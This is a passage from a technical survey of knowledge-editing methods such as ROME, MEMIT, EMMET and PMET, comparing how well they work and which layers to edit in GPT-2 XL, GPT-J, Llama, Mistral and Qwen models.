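A value of MEMIT's weight λ tuned for GPT-J does not carry over to Llama-type models either. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a LLaMA model, with 100,000 text samples for both. If C is the average of kkᵀ, then the average of kᵀC⁻¹k over the same text is the inner width, because it equals the trace of C⁻¹C. Dividing kᵀC⁻¹k by λ gives the q in MEMIT's shrinkage factor q/(1+q). For an average key in GPT-J, q is 16,384/15,000, or 1.09, and a one-layer edit covers 52% of the distance to its target.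 For a LLaMA with an inner width of 11,008, q is 2.75 and the edit covers 73%. The lower weight therefore makes edits stronger but protects other text less.

### Extreme activations

Llama-type models produce a few activations far larger than all others, mostly at the start token, and some of these models depend heavily on a single weight in an early down-projection. Both could affect C and the edit, and the direction of each effect follows from the algebra.

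The start token attends only to itself, so in a given layer it has the same key in every text. As an illustration, suppose that one entry of this key is 1,000, that the same entry has a mean square of 1 over all other tokens, and that one token in 440 is a start token. The entry's mean square over all tokens is then about 2,270, so C⁻¹ weights it by about 1/2,270 instead of 1, ignoring correlations with other entries. If a subject's key has a 1 in this entry, the entry adds about 0.44 to the subject's overlap with the start token. It would have added 1,000 if the sample had left out the start tokens.

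If the sample includes large activations, the edit therefore has little effect on the outputs they produce. It also changes a dominant weight little, since ROME changes each column of W_down in proportion to the matching entry of C⁻¹k, and that entry shrinks when the channel has a huge mean square. The danger is estimating C on text without start tokens and then running the model with them. Comparing edits made with and without start tokens in the sample would show how much this matters in a real model.

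The largest 16-bit floating-point number is 65,504, so any activation of 256 or more overflows when squared. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* performs its LLaMA edits in 16-bit precision but computes C in 32-bit.

### Two different keys in one formula

The mixture of averaged and bare keys in the original ROME code harms Llama-2-7B as well as the GPT models. Writing k̄ for the averaged key and k° for the key of the bare prompt, *Rebuilding ROME* gives the update in the code as

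(v* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k°)

This update does return exactly v* for the bare prompt, which explains why the edits seemed to work. It goes wrong when the denominator comes close to zero. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* measured both parts of the fraction for facts whose single edit had ruined a model, and for 1,000 other CounterFact facts. It also measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. In each cell the value for the ruinous facts comes first:

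| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average norm of the numerator | 168.55 / 79.91 | 140.27 / 88.69 | 4.57 / 16.52 |
| Average size of the denominator | 0.04 / 9.60 | 0.04 / 12.78 | 0.01 / 2.63 |
| Highest perplexity, original code | 26,085 / 74.3 | 25,909 / 50.8 | 10,575 / 36.7 |
| Highest perplexity, averaged key throughout | 70.7 / 70.3 | 51.8 / 50.6 | 33.2 / 33.6 |
| Perplexity before editing | 68.8 | 49.0 | 33.2 |

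Dividing the averages suggests that a ruinous update was about 500 times as large as a normal one in both GPT models. In Llama-2-7B it was between 50 and 150 times as large, and the rounding of 0.01 prevents a more exact estimate. The cause and the fix were the same in all three models.

Which facts trigger the failure depends on the architecture. In the GPT models, nearly all of them have one-token subjects at the start of the prompt, so the bare key is the unusual first-token key, while the averaged key is not. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B collapsed on these same facts only after the experimenters removed the start token. Position embeddings explain only part of this. Giving the first token the second token's position embedding cut the average perplexity after a collapse-inducing edit from 19,878 to 1,398 in GPT-2 XL, but did not help Llama-2-7B at all.

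Editing any one of 21 facts among the 21,919 in CounterFact ruins Llama-2-7B, and the subjects of these facts all end in a period. The same edits do no harm in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B or the GPT models, and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* does not explain the difference. One possible cause is that Llama-2-7B tends to produce extreme activations at the first period of a text as well as at the start token. The sample prefixes in *Rebuilding ROME* all end in a period, such as "On this day.", so the subject's period is no longer the first when a prefix comes before it.

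In Llama-2-7B, as in GPT-2 XL, troublesome edits stored under the averaged key mostly failed on the bare prompt. Only 18.65% of the 21 or so edits worked, compared with 91.27% when one of the random prefixes preceded the prompt. The rate with a prefix was about the same as for ordinary facts.

For GPT-J after 5,000 edits in a row, *Rebuilding ROME* reports an overall score of 80.2 with the averaged key throughout, 75.6 with the bare key throughout and 57.5 with the original mixture of the two. Averaging over prefixes therefore helps, but using the same kind of key throughout helps more.

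### How far keys move

An averaged key is useful only if the subject's key stays close to it in new text. Yan and colleagues measured this in layer 5 of Llama-2-7B for 100 CounterFact facts. They compared the original key k with a new key k′ by computing kᵀC⁻¹k′, which they call whitened similarity, and dividing it by kᵀC⁻¹k so that the original key scores 1. This ratio scales an edit's effect on other keys, so at 0.4 the MLP's output moves by only 40% of the intended change.

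They altered each prompt in three ways. First, they reworded the subject, for example as "Republic of Slovenia" instead of "Slovenia", using ten variants per subject written by GPT-4o-mini. This brought the similarity below 0.4 in most cases, and sometimes down to that of random keys. Shuffling the subject's tokens did the same. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text left the similarity between 0.2 and 0.9.

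Keys of different subjects can also lie too close together. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys near that of Michael Jordan and found a passage on career assists that ends in "Kobe", with a similarity of 3,899. For the BMW Z3 they found the Toyota Celica, with 3,570. They consider anything above 2,500 extremely high. But these scores are not divided by kᵀC⁻¹k, so they do not measure what share of an edit to one subject would carry over to the other. If C is an average, a key in Llama-2-7B has an average similarity of 11,008 with itself. About a third of an edit to Jordan would then carry over to Kobe, if Jordan's key has this average value.

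For Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, Yan and colleagues report edit success and no key similarities. An edit counts as successful here only if the new object becomes the most probable answer. The table gives the results on 400 CounterFact facts in per cent, for ROME alone and then with their remedy, the Robust Edit Pathway (REP):

| | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 100.0 → 100.0 | 99.9 → 99.8 | 99.6 → 99.4 |
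| Reworded subject | 62.6 → 75.5 | 71.8 → 84.8 | 62.7 → 75.6 |
| Shuffled subject | 13.7 → 28.7 | 14.3 → 41.6 | 18.1 → 65.4 |
| Long unrelated context | 89.8 → 91.3 | 94.4 → 94.7 | 93.9 → 95.8 |
| Related facts left intact | 96.1 → 94.6 | 94.1 → 92.8 | 95.6 → 91.0 |

ROME alone did better on reworded subjects than expected from the similarities. Edited values have much larger norms than the originals in Llama-2-7B, so even a fraction of the edit can be enough to change the answer. Losses were larger on zsRE, where success with long context was 68.3% for Llama-2, 78.3% for Mistral and 77.5% for Qwen2, and success with reworded subjects was between 44% and 56%.

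REP inserts a small trained module between the key and W_down:

k̂ = gate(k) · proj(k) + k

The gate controls whether each token's key changes, and the projection moves the key towards the one under which ROME stored the fact. Training takes ten steps on reworded, shuffled and lengthened versions of the subject. It maximises the whitened similarity between k̂ and the stored key. k̂ is first scaled to unit length, because the module otherwise raised the similarity by making keys longer. A second term keeps the module from changing the stored key itself.

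The table covers variants of the subject that REP had not trained on. For variants it had trained on, success with reworded subjects in Llama-2 rose from 61.0% to 88.0%, so much of the gain depends on anticipating how people will refer to the subject. The gains on shuffled names are of doubtful value because strings such as "ia Sloven" do not name anything. REP also reduces specificity. The headline figure is a loss of under 1.6 points, which holds for Llama-2-7B, but in Qwen2-7B the share of related facts left intact fell by 4.6 points with ROME and by 16.1 with EMMET. The REP module also has to run whenever the model does, so the edit is no longer just a change to the weights.

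### Assumptions 2 and 3 in Llama-type models

The assumption that one subject gives nearly one key holds only in a narrower form. A Llama-2 key usually stays close enough to its average when other text precedes the subject, but a different name for the same subject gives a largely different key. Yan and colleagues measured no GPT model, so it is still unknown whether gating makes this worse than in GPT-2.

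The assumption that C can be estimated and inverted holds in Llama-2-7B too, though the estimate requires more keys relative to the inner width than in the GPT models. The two assumptions are connected because whitened similarity depends on C⁻¹. A poor estimate of C can make two keys of one subject look further apart than they are and weaken the edit on a paraphrase.

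## Finding the layer to edit in Llama, Qwen and other dense transformers

ROME also requires choosing which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues chose it by causal tracing in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, expecting that the best place to overwrite a fact is where the model recalls it. This could fail in newer models if they recall facts somewhere other than in early or middle MLPs, or if the layer where a model recalls a fact is not the best one to edit. Layer numbers below count from zero unless stated otherwise.

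### Where 17 models recall facts

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared five GPT models, three Llama 3 models, five Qwen2.5 models and four distillations of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models trained to imitate it. For each model they took 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly, and tested attention and MLPs separately at the last subject token:

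- *Restoring.* As in ordinary tracing, they put noise on the subject and then put back the clean output of attention or of the MLP.
- *Severing.* They restored a whole hidden state but kept attention or the MLP in its corrupted state, and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.
- *Knockout.* Without any noise, they set the output of attention or of the MLPs to zero in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's 50 most probable tokens resembled words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.

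Choe and colleagues cover four small models in their main text. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, early MLPs mattered most in all three tests. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek distillation of the same size, restoring early attention had a large effect, most of it in a single layer. Knocking out early attention in these two models removed many of the subject-related words. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models recall facts more through early attention than through MLPs.

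Their severing test does not support this. The table gives the drop in indirect effect after they severed the layers with the most concentrated effects, in per cent:

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1 | 83.6 |

By this measure Qwen depends on its MLPs nearly as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that information can flow around a severed attention layer by other routes, so they trust the knockout more. But the last token of a name gets information from the tokens before it through early attention, so removing early attention should damage recall wherever the fact is stored. The researchers partly address this by repeating the restoring test with 100 one-token subjects, for which the effect of early attention in Qwen remained. The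 knockout also counts any word connected with the subject, not only the answer to the prompt. Early attention clearly matters in small Qwen models, but the evidence that it matters instead of the MLPs is weak.

The appendix adds the larger models, and some of its results do not fit the main text:

| Models | Restoring | Knockout | Fits the main text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT family | early MLPs, plus early attention in GPT-2 Large | early MLPs in most models | yes |
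| Llama-3.1-8B | early MLPs | early MLPs | yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | early MLPs, no clear attention effect | early attention | no |
| Qwen2.5 family | early attention and early MLPs | early attention in most models | partly |
| DeepSeek distillation, Llama-8B | no clear attention effect | early MLPs | yes |
| DeepSeek distillation, Qwen-7B | early attention and early MLPs | inconsistent | unclear |
| DeepSeek distillation, Qwen-14B | early attention and early MLPs | early attention and early MLPs | partly |

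The two tests give opposite results for Llama-3.2-3B, and only the restoring test supports the main text's claim that Llama models recall facts in MLPs. The appendix is also inconsistent about the 14B distillation, which a summary table lists only under early attention.

Gating cannot explain the difference between the families, because Llama and Qwen both have gated MLPs. Choe and colleagues also compared inner width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size, and none of these separated the models that relied on attention from those that did not.

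In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture in Qwen2.5-7B using 1,000 prompts. Restoring attention helped most in roughly layers 1 to 5, and restoring MLPs helped most in the middle layers at the last subject token.

### What early-attention recall would mean for an MLP edit

Choe and colleagues tested no edits. They nevertheless recommend that editing methods for Qwen target attention more than MLPs.

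If early attention does supply many of a Qwen model's facts, the residual stream at the last subject token would already contain the old answer when it reached the edited MLP. ROME could still work, because it searches for v* with the old answer present and can find a vector that outweighs it. But the old answer would remain in the model and could return whenever a prompt's key did not match the stored one. Attention in layers below the edit could also copy the old answer from the subject to later tokens, so that it reached the end of the prompt without passing through the edited matrix.

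In practice MLP edits work well on Qwen. ROME changed the most probable answer in 99.6% of the Qwen2-7B edits by Yan and colleagues. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether editing attention as well would help. Their method, IntAttn-Edit, applies MEMIT's least-squares update to the down-projections and also to attention's output matrix, which is linear and adds its result to the residual stream just as W_down does. It multiplies the attention updates by α and the MLP updates by 1 − α, where

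α = (sum of attention effects) / (sum of attention effects + sum of MLP effects)

The effects come from tracing, and they measure how far restoring a layer reopens the gap in score between the right answer and a common wrong one. This gave an α of 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B. The table shows the percentage of successful zsRE edits, for MEMIT and then for the joint method:

| Facts inserted together | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
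|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.7 → 92.7 | 95.4 → 97.0 |
| 300 | 84.3 → 87.8 | 91.4 → 94.0 |
| 500 | 83.6 → 86.2 | 91.1 → 92.1 |

MEMIT edits only MLPs, yet it succeeds on more than 90% of facts in Qwen. The joint method improves on this slightly, but its average gain is larger in Mistral (2.4 points) than in Qwen (1.7 points), even though attention has three times the share in Qwen. If the gain came from reaching facts stored in attention, we would expect it to be larger in Qwen. Giving attention too much of the update also lowered edit success in both models.

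### Does tracing predict which layer edits best?

The recommendation to edit attention in Qwen assumes that one should edit where the model recalls the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found almost no support for it.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one by restoring MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers at a time. The effects of many facts peaked well outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 (here counting from one). They then edited each fact with ROME at layer 6, which is layer 5 in ROME's code, and at eight other layers between the first and the last. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

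rewrite score = (P_after(o*) − P_before(o*)) / (1 − P_before(o*))

Tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit, because edits at a given layer did not generally work better for facts with a large tracing effect there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%.

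ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the choice of layer mattered less than the figure of 94.7% suggests. Most of the variance must therefore come from failures at the last layer. The regression errors are consistent with this, since they imply a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is what would result if nearly all edits failed at one of eight layers. Tracing also has little variation to predict where almost every edit succeeds.

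This objection is weaker for paraphrases, because their scores vary much more within a layer. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance in paraphrase scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%. The result also held when Hase and colleagues used zsRE, used GPT-2 XL, traced only at the last subject token, or zeroed MLP outputs instead of adding noise. Even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects fell within a few layers, tracing added only 0.2 points.

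They then tried tasks closer to tracing. Tracing barely predicted success at erasing or strengthening a fact, even though knowing where a fact is might help more with these than with replacing it. It predicted success best on an artificial task they call fact forcing, which edits the model to give the *true* answer when noise garbles the subject, as in a tracing run. There, tracing raised the explained variance by at most 3.2 points, and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than editing the layer that tracing pointed to.

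One can reply that Meng and colleagues averaged tracing effects over many facts and picked one layer for all of them. Such an average can be useful even if it predicts nothing about single facts. Hase and colleagues give tracing some credit of this kind, because it identified the last subject token, which is where ROME works best.

How well average tracing effects identify good layers to edit seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares average tracing effects with average edit success across layers in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working beyond the layers with strong tracing effects. Two other ways of locating facts, one based on gradients and one on knocking out MLPs, agreed closely with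 tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream does not come from a peculiarity of tracing.

### Why a successful edit does not show where the fact was

ROME began as a test of whether middle MLP layers store facts. Editing these layers changes the model's answer, but it would do so even if the fact were stored elsewhere.

This is because an edit adds v* − Wk to the residual stream at the last subject token. Other layers may add information about the old answer before or after this point, and the search for v* takes all of it into account. The edit can therefore succeed even if the edited matrix never contained the old fact, as long as later layers can use the new vector.

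Hase and colleagues hypothesize this kind of overriding: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also find it puzzling, since swapping a transformer's layers usually ruins the model, and one might expect a fact inserted at the wrong depth to be unreadable. They do not resolve the puzzle.

Evidence from Llama-2-7B points the same way. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited zsRE facts with the corrected version of ROME, both at random layers (the average of three) and at a layer picked by their own method. The table gives efficacy and then generalization, in per cent:

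| Model | Random layers | Selected layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 85.4 / 59.2 | 98.5 / 81.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.8 / 81.2 | 96.3 / 89.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 82.0 / 76.9 | 95.4 / 88.0 |

In Llama-2-7B, editing a random layer works almost as well as editing a carefully chosen one when the model is tested on the edited question. Success on that question is therefore almost no evidence of where the model stored the fact. The choice of layer matters more for paraphrases, where random layers score nearly nine points lower. A single successful edit can't support a claim about location, because an experimenter would have to show that edits work better there than elsewhere, and ideally that they work better where the evidence of storage is stronger.

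### Layer sweeps on gated models

If tracing is an unreliable guide, one can edit every layer and compare the results. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, did this for Llama-3-8B, citing Hase and colleagues as the reason. They made 1,000 separate CounterFact edits at each of the 32 layers, with ROME and with a single-layer version of MEMIT, and ranked the layers by overall score. The two methods scored almost the same at each layer, and both did best at layer 1, the model's second layer. Layer 1 was also best in a sweep of Llama-2-7B with MEMIT.

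The overall scores at layer 1 were 94.15 for ROME and 94.10 for MEMIT. The same figures appear in the paper's appendix as MEMIT results from a tuning run with 1,024 facts at a time, so one of the two tables is probably wrong. The sweep also tested only single edits and their immediate neighbours, so it doesn't show whether editing such an early layer does more harm to the model's other abilities.

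Tracing would not have pointed to layer 1. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced the closely related Llama-3.1-8B in *Moir*, a paper about estimating the key covariance from text that the model itself generates. In the instruction-tuned model, restoring the hidden state at layer 4 recovered 34% of the lost probability, compared with 11% at layer 1. In the base model, layer 1 was not among the ten layers with the strongest effects.

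Their results for newer models also show how far apart the peaks can lie. They used 100 CounterFact prompts per model and kept those for which the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by more than one percentage point:

| Model | Usable prompts | Peak layer | Share recovered at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 62 | 4 of 32 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 58 | 4 of 32 | 34% |
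| OLMo-2-7B, base | 52 | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| OLMo-2-7B, instruction-tuned | 51 | 12 of 32 | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 48 | 8 of 36 | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 14 of 36 | 112% |

A share above 100% means that the restored run gave the right answer a higher probability than the clean run did. In Qwen3-8B, restoring any one of layers 8 to 17 recovered at least about 70%. This broad plateau suggests that storage is less localised than Kwon and colleagues infer from the high values. They also restored whole hidden states, which contain everything that attention and MLPs have added up to that layer. A large effect at layer 14 therefore shows that the information is present by then, but not which module put it there. The peak moved by six layers between the base and final versions of Qwen3-8B, so a layer chosen on one version may not suit the other.

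Datta and colleagues tested whether it is worth choosing a separate layer for each fact. They swept the layers of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma3-12B on five test sets and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole set. With the single layer, efficacy in Llama-2-7B was at most about one percentage point lower on zsRE, CounterFact and two other sets. In Gemma3-12B it was unchanged on CounterFact, about two points lower on zsRE and 7.6 points lower on WikiBio, which has long texts. One good layer is therefore enough for most purposes. Good layers were mostly the same across test sets but lay in different parts of different models, which is a reason not to copy a layer number from one model to another.

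Their comparison is less unfavourable to tracing than that of Hase and colleagues. Layers chosen by tracing did better than random ones, but often worse than the best layer. On WikiBio, tracing's choice gave Gemma3-12B an efficacy of 68.2%, compared with 85.4% for the best single layer. The choice of layer seems to matter less in multimodal editing. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports 95.2% efficacy on Gemma3 at layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% at the last three layers, using an editor that learns its weight changes from examples.

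A full sweep takes a lot of compute, but it does not need the full test set. Datta and colleagues found that testing on 10% of a set usually identified the same layer as testing on the remaining 90%, or one nearly as good. Their own method needs no trial edits. For each layer, it takes the inner product of two gradients with respect to that layer's weights, one for the old answer and one for the new. It sums these products over a sample of facts and picks the layer with the largest sum. This was 30 to 60 times faster than a sweep on GPT-2 XL, and the chosen layers gave overall scores about 2% higher than layers chosen by tracing, averaged over editing methods and test sets.

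### The layers that experiments and public code use

Published edits of gated models use layers chosen in quite different ways:

| Model | Edited layers | Basis of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, for comparison | 5 (ROME), 3–8 (MEMIT) | tracing |
| Llama-2-7B | 5 | probably copied from GPT-J |
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B | 1 | sweep by Yoon and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 3–8 | tracing by Kwon and colleagues |
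| Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | 4–8 | tracing, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues |
| OLMo-2-7B, instruction-tuned | 9–14 | tracing by Kwon and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 12–17 | tracing by Kwon and colleagues |

The practice of editing layer 5 in Llama-2-7B goes back at least to Yao and colleagues (2023), and Yan and colleagues also measured their keys there. The number was most likely carried over from GPT-J, which is also edited at layer 5 but has 28 layers rather than 32. Yoon and colleagues point out that their own sweep contradicts this choice for Llama-2-7B.

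The range 4–8 may have a similar history. Liu, Wang and colleagues ran their experiments in EasyEdit, a public library that implements ROME, MEMIT and many other editing methods and reads the layers from a settings file for each model. They attribute the range to tracing, but it is identical for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which differ in depth. They also describe the strongest MLP effects in Qwen as lying in the middle layers, and layers 4 to 8 of 28 are rather early for that. A shared default would better explain why both models have the same range.

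Copying GPT-J's layers probably does little harm in Llama models, since those layers are close to the ones with the largest tracing effects in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, layer 5 is not among the ten strongest layers in either version. Kwon and colleagues tried edits only within the range they had traced, so their results don't show whether the copied layer would work worse there.

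## How well edits work on Llama, Mistral and Qwen

Edit scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the model and the formula are the same. Gupta and colleagues tested ROME on single facts in Llama-2-7B and measured a specificity of 80.8%. EMMET has the same formula for a single fact, but Gupta, Lu and colleagues measured its specificity in Llama-2-7B at only 59.0% in their covariance experiments. This 22-point gap is larger than most differences between architectures.

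A comparison between gated models and GPT models should therefore use experiments that ran both with the same code. Besides Gupta and colleagues, three groups did this. In *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) inserted 1,000 facts at a time into GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits in sequence to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the AlphaEdit experiments and added five smaller models.

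### The scores side by side

The table gives overall scores on CounterFact. Layers are in the order GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, gated model.

| Regime and method | Source | Edits | Layers | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Gated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact: ROME (same as EMMET) | Gupta and colleagues | 1,000 separate | 17, 5, 5 | 89.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 (Llama-2-7B) |
| One fact: MEMIT, one layer | Gupta and colleagues | 1,000 separate | 17, 5, 5 | 89.5 | 92.3 | 90.9 (Llama-2-7B) |
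| One fact: MEMIT, spread | Gupta and colleagues | 1,000 separate | 13–17, 3–8, 4–8 | 89.9 | 92.3 | 90.6 (Llama-2-7B) |
| One batch: MEMIT | Baghel and colleagues | 1,000 together | EasyEdit defaults | 83.0 | 94.3 | 83.7 (Llama-2-7B) |
| One batch: PMET | Baghel and colleagues | 1,000 together | EasyEdit defaults | 58.3 | 93.7 | 90.3 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Sequence: ROME | Baghel and colleagues | 1,000 in turn | one, EasyEdit default | 64 | 61 | 55 (Llama-2-7B) |
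| Sequence: ROME | Fang and colleagues | 2,000 in turn | one | 52.8 | 54.5 | 57.7 (Llama-3-8B) |
| Sequence: MEMIT | Fang and colleagues | 2,000, in batches of 100 | several | 77.4 | 82.6 | 59.9 (Llama-3-8B) |
| Sequence: AlphaEdit | Fang and colleagues | 2,000, in batches of 100 | several | 83.9 | 89.2 | 84.6 (Llama-3-8B) |

Fang and colleagues do not report overall scores, so the ones in the table are calculated from their three percentages. Baghel and colleagues measure specificity by comparing the edited model's answers about neighbouring subjects with the unedited model's answers rather than with the truth, which is a more lenient test. Scores are therefore comparable within a row but not always between rows.

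In most rows the gated model falls between the two GPT models. Gupta and colleagues note that GPT-J is unusually easy to edit, and they therefore consider it a poor model for judging editing methods. Comparing Llama only with GPT-J will make gated models look worse than comparing it only with GPT-2 XL.

### One fact in a fresh model

ROME makes single edits about as well in Llama-2-7B as in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Its overall score was 0.7 points lower in Llama-2-7B than in GPT-J and 2.1 points higher than in GPT-2 XL. Efficacy was 100% in all three models, and generalization was 96.7% in Llama-2-7B, 97.3% in GPT-J and 97.9% in GPT-2 XL.

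The new object's average lead over the old one followed a similar pattern. On the edited prompt, it was at least 99.8 percentage points in every model. On paraphrases, it was 68.7 points in Llama-2, 73.7 in GPT-J and 71.7 in GPT-2 XL, so the edit carried over slightly less strongly in Llama-2.

Single-layer MEMIT closely matched ROME in the GPT models but was weaker in Llama-2, where generalization fell to 91.7% and the average lead on paraphrases to 57.8 points, while specificity rose by two points. One would expect this if MEMIT's least-squares compromise stopped further short of the target in Llama-2. Spreading the edit over layers 4 to 8 raised generalization to 98.0% but lowered specificity from 82.8% to 77.8%, leaving the overall score almost unchanged.

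Yan and colleagues found that single ROME edits also work in Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. They did not test a GPT model for comparison, so their results don't show whether the edits work better or worse than in GPT-J.

### One batch of facts

EMMET keeps ROME's exact constraint for several facts at once. With K₁ and M₁ holding the new keys and values, as in MEMIT's formula, its change to W is

ΔW = (M₁ − WK₁) D⁻¹ K₁ᵀC⁻¹, where D = K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁

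For one fact, D is the number kᵀC⁻¹k and the formula reduces to ROME's. For several facts, each entry of D is the whitened similarity of two keys, and D becomes nearly singular when two keys are almost the same. If two keys each have similarity a with themselves and 0.99a with each other, the smaller eigenvalue of D is 0.01a. To return different values for these two keys, EMMET has to amplify their small difference 100 times as much as it would amplify a single key.

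Gupta and colleagues found that D was often close to singular in this way, and they stabilised it by adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry. The exact constraint is then gone. In fact, for any number α,

(D + αI)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹ = K₁ᵀ(αC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

and the right-hand side is MEMIT's formula with the weight λ set to α. Stabilised EMMET is therefore MEMIT with a different weight. If the experimenter also multiplies C by some λ in EMMET, the result is MEMIT with weight 0.1λ. This may explain two of their findings: that the two methods performed almost identically up to batches of 10,000, and that EMMET needed a larger weight on old knowledge to reach the same peak.

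Results varied much more between models than between methods. When editing a single layer, MEMIT handled batches of up to about 4,096 facts in GPT-J and 1,024 in GPT-2 XL, but only 256 in Llama-2-7B. These limits are rough because Gupta and colleagues mostly quadrupled the batch size from one test to the next. For larger batches, spreading the edit over several layers helped the GPT models but not Llama-2.

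The width of the edited matrix doesn't explain this. A wider matrix can hold more independent keys, and Llama-2's inner width of 11,008 is between those of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Relative to width, GPT-J took one fact per 4 entries of the key, GPT-2 XL one per 6 and Llama-2 one per 43.

Baghel and colleagues provide a clue to what goes wrong. They split an edit into two steps, finding the ideal hidden state and writing it into the weights, and measured how well the model predicted the new answer after each step. They averaged 1/P(o*) over the edits, so a score of 1 is perfect. The remaining rows of the table give the percentage of cases in which the desired answer was the most probable. For neighbours, the desired answer is the one from before the edit.

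| After one batch of 1,000 CounterFact edits | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, average 1/P(o*) with ideal states | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| MEMIT, average 1/P(o*) after the weight change | 11,361 | 2.25 | 200 |
| MEMIT, edited prompt | 79.0 | 99.0 | 91.7 |
| MEMIT, neighbour prompts | 75.0 | 69.3 | 29.3 |
| PMET, edited prompt | 21.7 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| PMET, neighbour prompts | 91.7 | 68.3 | 76.3 |

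With the ideal states in place, Llama-2 predicted the new answers at least as well as the GPT models did. So the search for new values works in a gated model, and the drop in performance comes from writing 1,000 of them into shared matrices. A few failures dominate these averages, since a single fact with a probability of one in 100,000 adds 100 to an average over 1,000 facts. An average of 200 is therefore compatible with 91.7% success.

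MEMIT's weakness in Llama-2 was poor specificity, a problem its variant PMET did not have. MEMIT searches for a change to the whole residual stream and edits the MLP weights to produce all of it. PMET searches for separate changes to the attention and MLP outputs, and writes only the MLP part into the weights. In Llama-2, this raised the share of neighbouring facts left intact from 29.3% with MEMIT to 76.3% with PMET, using the same gated MLP and the same library. On zsRE, PMET's overall score was 77.3 in Llama-2 and 72.7 in GPT-J, counting an answer only if it was the model's most probable one.

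For edits that fail, Baghel and colleagues propose repeating the whole procedure on the edited model until the two averages differ by no more than 1. With MEMIT, this took two rounds in GPT-J and four in GPT-2 XL, where efficacy rose from 79.0% to 99.7%. In Llama-2, a second round of MEMIT severely damaged the model: the new answer ranked first for only 14.3% of edited prompts, and perplexity on ordinary text rose from 42 to 9,370. A second round of PMET did not cause such damage in Llama-2.

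They also tried to protect neighbouring facts by including one in the search for the new value. Specificity, again counting most probable answers, rose from 52% to 86% with MEMIT in GPT-2 XL and from 63% to 81% in GPT-J, but fell from 70% to 26% with PMET in Llama-2. The Llama-2 comparison is uneven because the run with neighbouring facts never met the stopping rule and ran for ten rounds, while the run without them stopped after three.

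MEMIT also works with moderately sized batches in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Liu, Wang and colleagues used it to insert up to 500 facts at once into these models, but they did not test a GPT model for comparison.

### Many edits in sequence

ROME fails on every model after a thousand or more edits in a row. After Baghel and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits, the new answer was the most probable one for 1% of the edited prompts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and for none in Llama-2-7B. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 31–55 to above 7,000 across the three models.

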